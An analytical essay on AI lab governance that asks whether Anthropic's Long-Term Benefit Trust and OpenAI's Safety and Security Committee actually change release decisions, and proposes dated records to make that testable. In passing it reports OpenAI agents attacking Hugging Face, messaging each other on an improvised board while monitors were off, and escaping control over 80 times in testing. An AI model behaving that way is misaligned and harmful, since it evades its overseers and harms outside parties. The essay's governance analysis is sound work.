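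To go further, an investigator would need to know what the trustees thought of the pledge before they saw the proposed change. If they wanted to keep it, its disappearance is evidence that they had little influence, but if they wanted to drop it or didn't mind, the outcome can't show whether they had any. Earlier drafts would help, especially one in which staff had softened or removed a proposal because they expected the trustees to object.

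### The defenders' and the sceptics' readings

The same facts fit two accounts of the Trust.

| Public fact | Defenders' reading | Sceptics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| No public dispute between the trustees and management | Managers already plan around what the trustees would accept | The trustees share the founders' views or avoid a fight |
| The limit on Mythos came before the Trust's majority | Managers knew the majority was coming | Managers limited the model for their own reasons |
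| The new policy dropped the pledge to pause | The trustees agreed, or obtained something in return | The trustees objected and lost, or never pressed the point |
| The Trust chose experienced executives as directors | Managers take such people seriously | Investors would have chosen similar people |

Defenders of the Trust have a reasonable account of how it should work. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents it as part of a legal structure that commits the company to safety while letting investors profit. The trustees have no shares to protect, and they can replace three directors without anyone's approval. Managers who expect to work with those directors for years have some reason to avoid proposals that would alienate them.

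Sceptics reply that managers have little to fear from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Before the prospectus appeared, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The prospectus partly answers this objection by setting out the Trust's power over directors, but it also describes how others can end that power. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model for more tests, founders and employees could join forces to neutralize the trustees.

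In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion about founders and employees. He also called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". By that description, the trustees could do useful work, such as choosing competent directors, without ever changing a decision about a model.

The founders may never need to use the power to dissolve the Trust, since trustees who expect them to use it may not press an unwelcome demand. But a single co-founder who sided with the trustees could block the dissolution, which limits the threat. On balance, the sceptics have the stronger argument about formal power. The public evidence doesn't show who is right about influence, because nobody outside the company knows of a case in which the trustees and management wanted different things.

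Such a case would be most informative if it involved a lot of money, because when the same course is best for both safety and profit, the record would look the same whether or not the Trust had power. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

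### When the claim becomes unfalsifiable

The claim that the Trust silently restrains Anthropic can be tested only if its supporters say in advance what the trustees want. Suppose a supporter credits the Trust whenever the company is cautious and, whenever it takes a risk, concludes that the trustees must have approved. Every possible decision then fits the claim, so no decision is evidence for it. The absence of revised drafts also stops counting against the claim if the supporter says that managers anticipate the trustees so well that they never write a draft that needs revising.

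The trustees could make the claim that they influence policy without open disagreement testable by writing down and dating their view of a proposed change before they read management's draft. If the final policy moved toward their view in several such cases, and managers had known that view, the claim would have real support. If the policy never moved toward their view, defenders would have to give up the claim, at least for changes to the policy.

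Sceptics can also make their claim unfalsifiable. If they attribute every appointment by Anthropic's Trust to the founders and every cautious decision to management, nothing could count as evidence of the Trust's influence. A sceptic should be able to name an appointment that would change their mind, such as that of a researcher whom the founders had opposed and who had publicly urged Anthropic to delay a model.

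## Missing, private and self-interested records

The documents that could settle most of these arguments, such as a revised draft or a letter refusing approval, are in company files that outsiders cannot see. A critic of OpenAI's SSC can argue that somebody would have heard if it had ever overruled management, and a supporter can reply that a confidential committee leaves no public trace. Which argument is stronger depends on how likely evidence of an overruling would have been to become public.

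### When silence counts as evidence

Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, discuss cases in which researchers cannot document key steps in a causal chain. They advise looking at how the evidence in a case is produced before treating a gap as a sign that nothing happened. An outsider can read a company document only if somebody created it, kept it and released it.

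Records of the Hugging Face incident failed at each of these steps. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved, so they produced no records. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, which OpenAI accidentally wiped when it rebuilt a server they had crashed, according to Not For Private Gain. California's attorney general later said that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly.

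The likelihood ratio for a missing piece of evidence is:

*ratio if missing = (1 − c × k × r) / (1 − f)*

Here *c* is the chance that somebody would have created the evidence if the claim were true, *k* is the chance that somebody would then have kept it, and *r* is the chance that it would then have reached the people looking for it. The last term, *f*, is the chance that those people would have seen such evidence if the claim were false.

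Suppose the claim is that a request from the SSC moved a launch date, and the missing evidence is a message in which a manager gives the request as the reason. If the claim were true, there might be an 80 percent chance that a manager wrote such a message and a 90 percent chance that the company kept it, but only a 5 percent chance that it became public. Together these give a 3.6 percent chance that the message is public. Such a message would hardly ever exist if the claim were false, so *f* is about zero and the ratio for not finding it is 0.96. A reader who gave the claim a 20 percent chance should now give it 19. If an examiner with access to the company's files had a 95 percent chance of finding the message if it had been kept, and found nothing, the ratio would be 0.32 and the reader should go from 20 percent to 7.

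People who say "there would be an email" are usually thinking about *c*, but for outsiders *r* matters more.

Even 95 percent is optimistic for a real examiner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to investigate the Hugging Face incident with a researcher from another organization. They had six days on site and acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

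The chance of release also depends on what a document shows. If OpenAI had a letter proving that its committee had stopped a launch against management's wishes, it would have a good reason to show it to the attorneys general, and perhaps to the public. Not finding such a letter is therefore slightly stronger evidence that none exists than not finding an embarrassing one. The evidence is still weak, because a company that publishes one letter will soon have to explain why it won't publish the others.

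### What keeps board records out of sight

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Directors generally have a duty to keep their company's business private, and the SSC treats its proceedings as confidential.

Legal privilege can hide more of the reasoning than of the decision. In American law it protects communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, but not the underlying facts, such as a launch date the lawyer knew. If a lawyer attends a committee meeting and the members discuss what the company might owe to people harmed by a model, the company can black out that part of the minutes, which may be where the members gave their reasons. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the board of OpenAI's nonprofit has its own lawyers. If the board shares lawyers with the corporation, it may need the corporation's consent to release their advice.

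Minutes are often thin because company lawyers expect them to be used in a lawsuit. A typical entry might read that the committee discussed the model's safeguards and approved the release, which is consistent with either an hour of argument or a two-minute formality. A committee without staff also has nobody assigned to take more detailed notes.

Minutes may miss an intervention that happens before the meeting. Suppose a committee's chair telephones the head of safety on Monday to say he will not support Thursday's launch without another test. She adds the test and moves the launch, and on Thursday the committee unanimously approves the new plan. The minutes would show only the approval, although the chair had intervened. This differs from an anticipated reaction because the chair did object, and the call log and the launch calendar would both have entries for Monday.

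A lawsuit can make records easier to obtain and also discourage people from creating them. A company that expects to be sued has to preserve relevant documents, and a court can order it to hand them over. But employees who know that opposing lawyers may read their messages tend to write fewer of them.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes the company's response to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If they are accurate, even a state with subpoena power had obtained little by November,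 so the lack of a public committee letter is almost no evidence that none exists. A trial might still make the SSC's minutes public.

### What Kolter declined to say

In his November 2025 interview with O'Brien, Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever had to halt or mitigate a release. His refusal is neither a denial nor a hint that it had. A chair who answered "no" when the committee had not acted and declined to comment when it had would reveal the answer by declining, so he can keep it secret only by refusing every time. If that was Kolter's practice, he was equally likely to refuse whether or not the committee had acted, and the likelihood ratio of his refusal is 1.

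The question also covered only halting or mitigating a release, whereas Kolter later testified in court to two formal requests for a delay. A committee can request a delay without halting a release, so a plain "no" in November 2025 would not have ruled out either request.

Nobody has published the dates of those requests, so it is unclear whether Kolter had anything to conceal when he spoke to O'Brien. The committee had been independent of management for a little over 13 months at the time of the interview and for about 20 months when he testified. If each request was equally likely to fall at any point in those 20 months, there is roughly a 90 percent chance that at least one came before the interview. This assumption is crude because the committee may have become more assertive after the agreements. Still, the estimate suggests that anyone who read his refusal as a sign of an idle committee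 was probably wrong about whether it had made requests, though not necessarily about whether they had any effect.

The interview also points to a second set of records, those of the corporation's board. Under California's agreement, Kolter has full observation rights at its meetings and access to the information it receives about safety decisions. If he objected at a meeting, the corporation's secretary may have noted it, even if the committee kept no minutes.

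### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

The same people may want a committee to look powerful at one time and irrelevant at another. While OpenAI was negotiating with the attorneys general, it benefited from having a committee that could stop a release. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and investors may then prefer to hear that the committee rarely stops a launch. A prospectus would probably list the committee's power to halt a release as a business risk, which would be evidence that the power exists but not that the committee has used it.

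Before an accident, a committee member would like people to think she held firm, but afterwards it may be safer for her not to have known. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27, 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not public whether anybody told the SSC. Its members have a reason to play down their part if they heard the advice and accepted it, while management has something to play down if nobody told them.

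The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation as defendants and calls them both "OpenAI", so they share an opponent. A director who testified that management had withheld information from the committee would help the state's case against the corporation and might not protect the Foundation from liability. Public statements by either about the committee's role therefore deserve less weight than usual while the case lasts.

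OpenAI's critics have interests too. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, as the magazine discloses under its article. Former employees know more than journalists but may have left on bad terms. The safest facts are those that people on opposite sides accept. For example, OpenAI's committee chair testified that the SSC made two formal requests, and Not For Private Gain believes him. They don't agree on what the requests changed.

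### What campaigners asked OpenAI to disclose

The agreements of October 2025 oblige OpenAI's corporation to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain recorded in September 2026 that none had appeared, with the first due soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October. It listed eight topics that the report should cover:

1. what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision, including the wording of the contract that gives the SSC its approval right
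2. when and how the SSC has used its authority
3. what money, staff and access to technology the SSC has, in figures that readers can compare from year to year
4. how OpenAI told the SSC about safety incidents, and what the committee did in response
5. how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between them, with examples
6. whether OpenAI would still stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and start assisting it, as its charter promises
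7. whether the nonprofit's control and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a sale of shares to the public
8. how the corporation decides which of its directors are independent

The second and fourth topics are the most relevant to whether the committee changes decisions. Under the second, the group wants to know what part the committee played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and when and how it required mitigations or delayed or halted releases. The group also wants OpenAI to publish the written consent that defines the committee's authority.

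Even full answers would leave out the baseline. If OpenAI disclosed that the SSC asked for a delay on March 3 and that the model came out on March 20, it would satisfy the request, but readers would not know what release date management had in mind on March 2.

Another weakness of the annual report is that the agreements make the corporation responsible for it, so managers would be describing how well the committee oversees them. The committee could write its own part, and the directors with the fewest divided loyalties could vouch for it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades the company a year after the agreements, Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. That leaves nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors with duties to both the nonprofit and the corporation.

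### What the embedded assessors may publish

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would start work. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will judge the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

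Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

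Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. If an engineer mentioned that a launch date had moved a week before the SSC met, Apollo would have to find the calendar or get OpenAI to attest to the change before publishing it. The rule most restricts the use of spoken evidence, which is often the only trace of an agreement reached before a meeting.

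These terms are better than earlier ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI developers about safety, that it had the final say on what went into its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Apollo's right to describe what OpenAI removed lets readers know that the evidence exists, so they don't mistake its absence for a sign that nothing happened. It also gives OpenAI a reason not to ask for too many removals, whatever the outcome of its announced procedure for resolving disputes.

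Critics object mostly to the limits on access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this work exist yet. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, and that the dismissals may make others reluctant to talk.

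For studying the SSC, the scope of the assessments matters more than the access. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and none examines whether a committee changed a decision. The closest to doing so is a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold for about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform decisions to release models. Transluce will not be able to share publicly its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

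The assessors may still produce useful evidence by accident. If METR warns OpenAI about a problem, METR will have its own dated copy of the warning, which an investigator could compare with the dates of the committee's request and the delay. The warning would also add a rival explanation for the delay, since management might have waited because of METR regardless of what the committee did.

### The smallest record that would help

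Four documents for each major release would make most claims about a safety committee testable.

| Document | What it contains | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Management's recommendation, dated and sealed before the committee's review | The proposed date, customers and safeguards, the test results so far, and any repairs already under way | The baseline |
| The committee's request and its reasons | What the committee wanted changed, the date, and which points staff had already raised | Whether the committee acted, and whether the idea was its own |
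| The launch calendar before and after the review | Every change to the date, who made it and when | Whether the date moved before the request or after it |
| A later public summary | An entry for every release that the committee reviewed, including those it approved without changes | How often its requests made a difference |

Sealing the recommendation stops management from revising its plan once it knows what the committee wants. The company could give a copy to an outside custodian, such as an accounting firm, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the text. When the company later releases the recommendation, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one. The file should also include some random characters, because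 a competitor could otherwise guess a short recommendation, such as "launch on June 1", and check the guess against the hash.

A published hash proves that a document existed on a certain day but not that it was the only one. Managers could publish hashes of one recommendation to launch and another to wait, then reveal whichever suited them. The company therefore has to number its recommendations and publish one hash for each release, or use a custodian who accepts only one recommendation per release.

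The summary also has to include reviews that changed nothing. If a company reported only the reviews in which its committee changed something, readers could not tell two changes in three reviews from two in sixty. The summary could omit model names and still give the dates management proposed, the dates of any requests and the release dates.

OpenAI already produces much of this under its Preparedness Framework. The main additions would be a sealed copy of the recommendation, the calendar's history and the summary. The baseline for the first Astra release is unknown because OpenAI's posts describe only what "we" decided. A sealed recommendation would show which launch date management had in mind before the SSC's review.

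A reliable record would also make missing evidence informative. In the earlier example, a true claim had a 3.6 percent chance of leaving visible evidence. If the evidence had a 95 percent chance of being created, the same chance of then being preserved, and the same chance of then being released, that figure would be about 86 percent. A reader who initially gave the claim a 20 percent chance of being true, and then found no request in the record, would lower that to about 3 percent. Critics would then have grounds to say that the committee had done nothing.

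### What it would cost

Directors who know their words will become public may speak less freely and move important conversations to unrecorded phone calls. This is the best argument against publishing full minutes. The four documents avoid much of this problem because they record what management proposed, what the committee asked for and what happened, but not who said what in between. A chair could still avoid making a formal request by calling a manager before the review. Sealing management's recommendation before the committee first hears about the release, rather than waiting until its final meeting, would catch most of these cases.

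Legal risk is harder to avoid. If a model harms people after management recommended its release and the committee asked unsuccessfully for a delay, the victims' lawyers will want the records of both the recommendation and the request. Company lawyers will therefore press for vague recommendations, but a recommendation to launch "when appropriate" gives no baseline for judging whether the committee changed the decision. The form should require a launch date. Publication could wait until the model is no longer on sale, although a court could still order the documents released sooner.

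Some details would help attackers, such as a description of a safeguard that had failed its tests. The company can leave these out of the summary without losing much, since process-tracing tests rely mostly on the dates. Nobody will write a formal recommendation during an emergency, such as AI agents attacking another company, but a short dated message stating what management intends to do would be enough.

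The record might also encourage staged disagreement. Managers who plan to launch on June 15 could recommend June 1, then agree when the committee asks for two more weeks. The committee would look strong and management would look responsible, but the launch would still happen on the day managers had planned. A committee worried about its reputation might also start requesting small changes just to have them on record.

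Records from the people preparing for the launch could expose a false date in the sealed recommendation. If the recommendation gave June 1 but Microsoft's notice and the booking for computing capacity both gave June 15, management never intended to launch on June 1. An examiner could also check whether recommended dates were always about two weeks earlier than the engineers' plans. Small requests made for show are easier to detect, because the summary would show many committee requests, few of which changed a date, a safeguard or the list of customers.

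The record seems worth keeping despite its drawbacks, at least for the few releases a year that raise serious safety questions. A developer might still refuse to keep it. Its lawyers would probably advise against it whether the committee was strong or weak, so a refusal would be weak evidence about the committee. Stopping would be stronger evidence if the developer had already kept the record for a few years and published a summary that made its committee look good.
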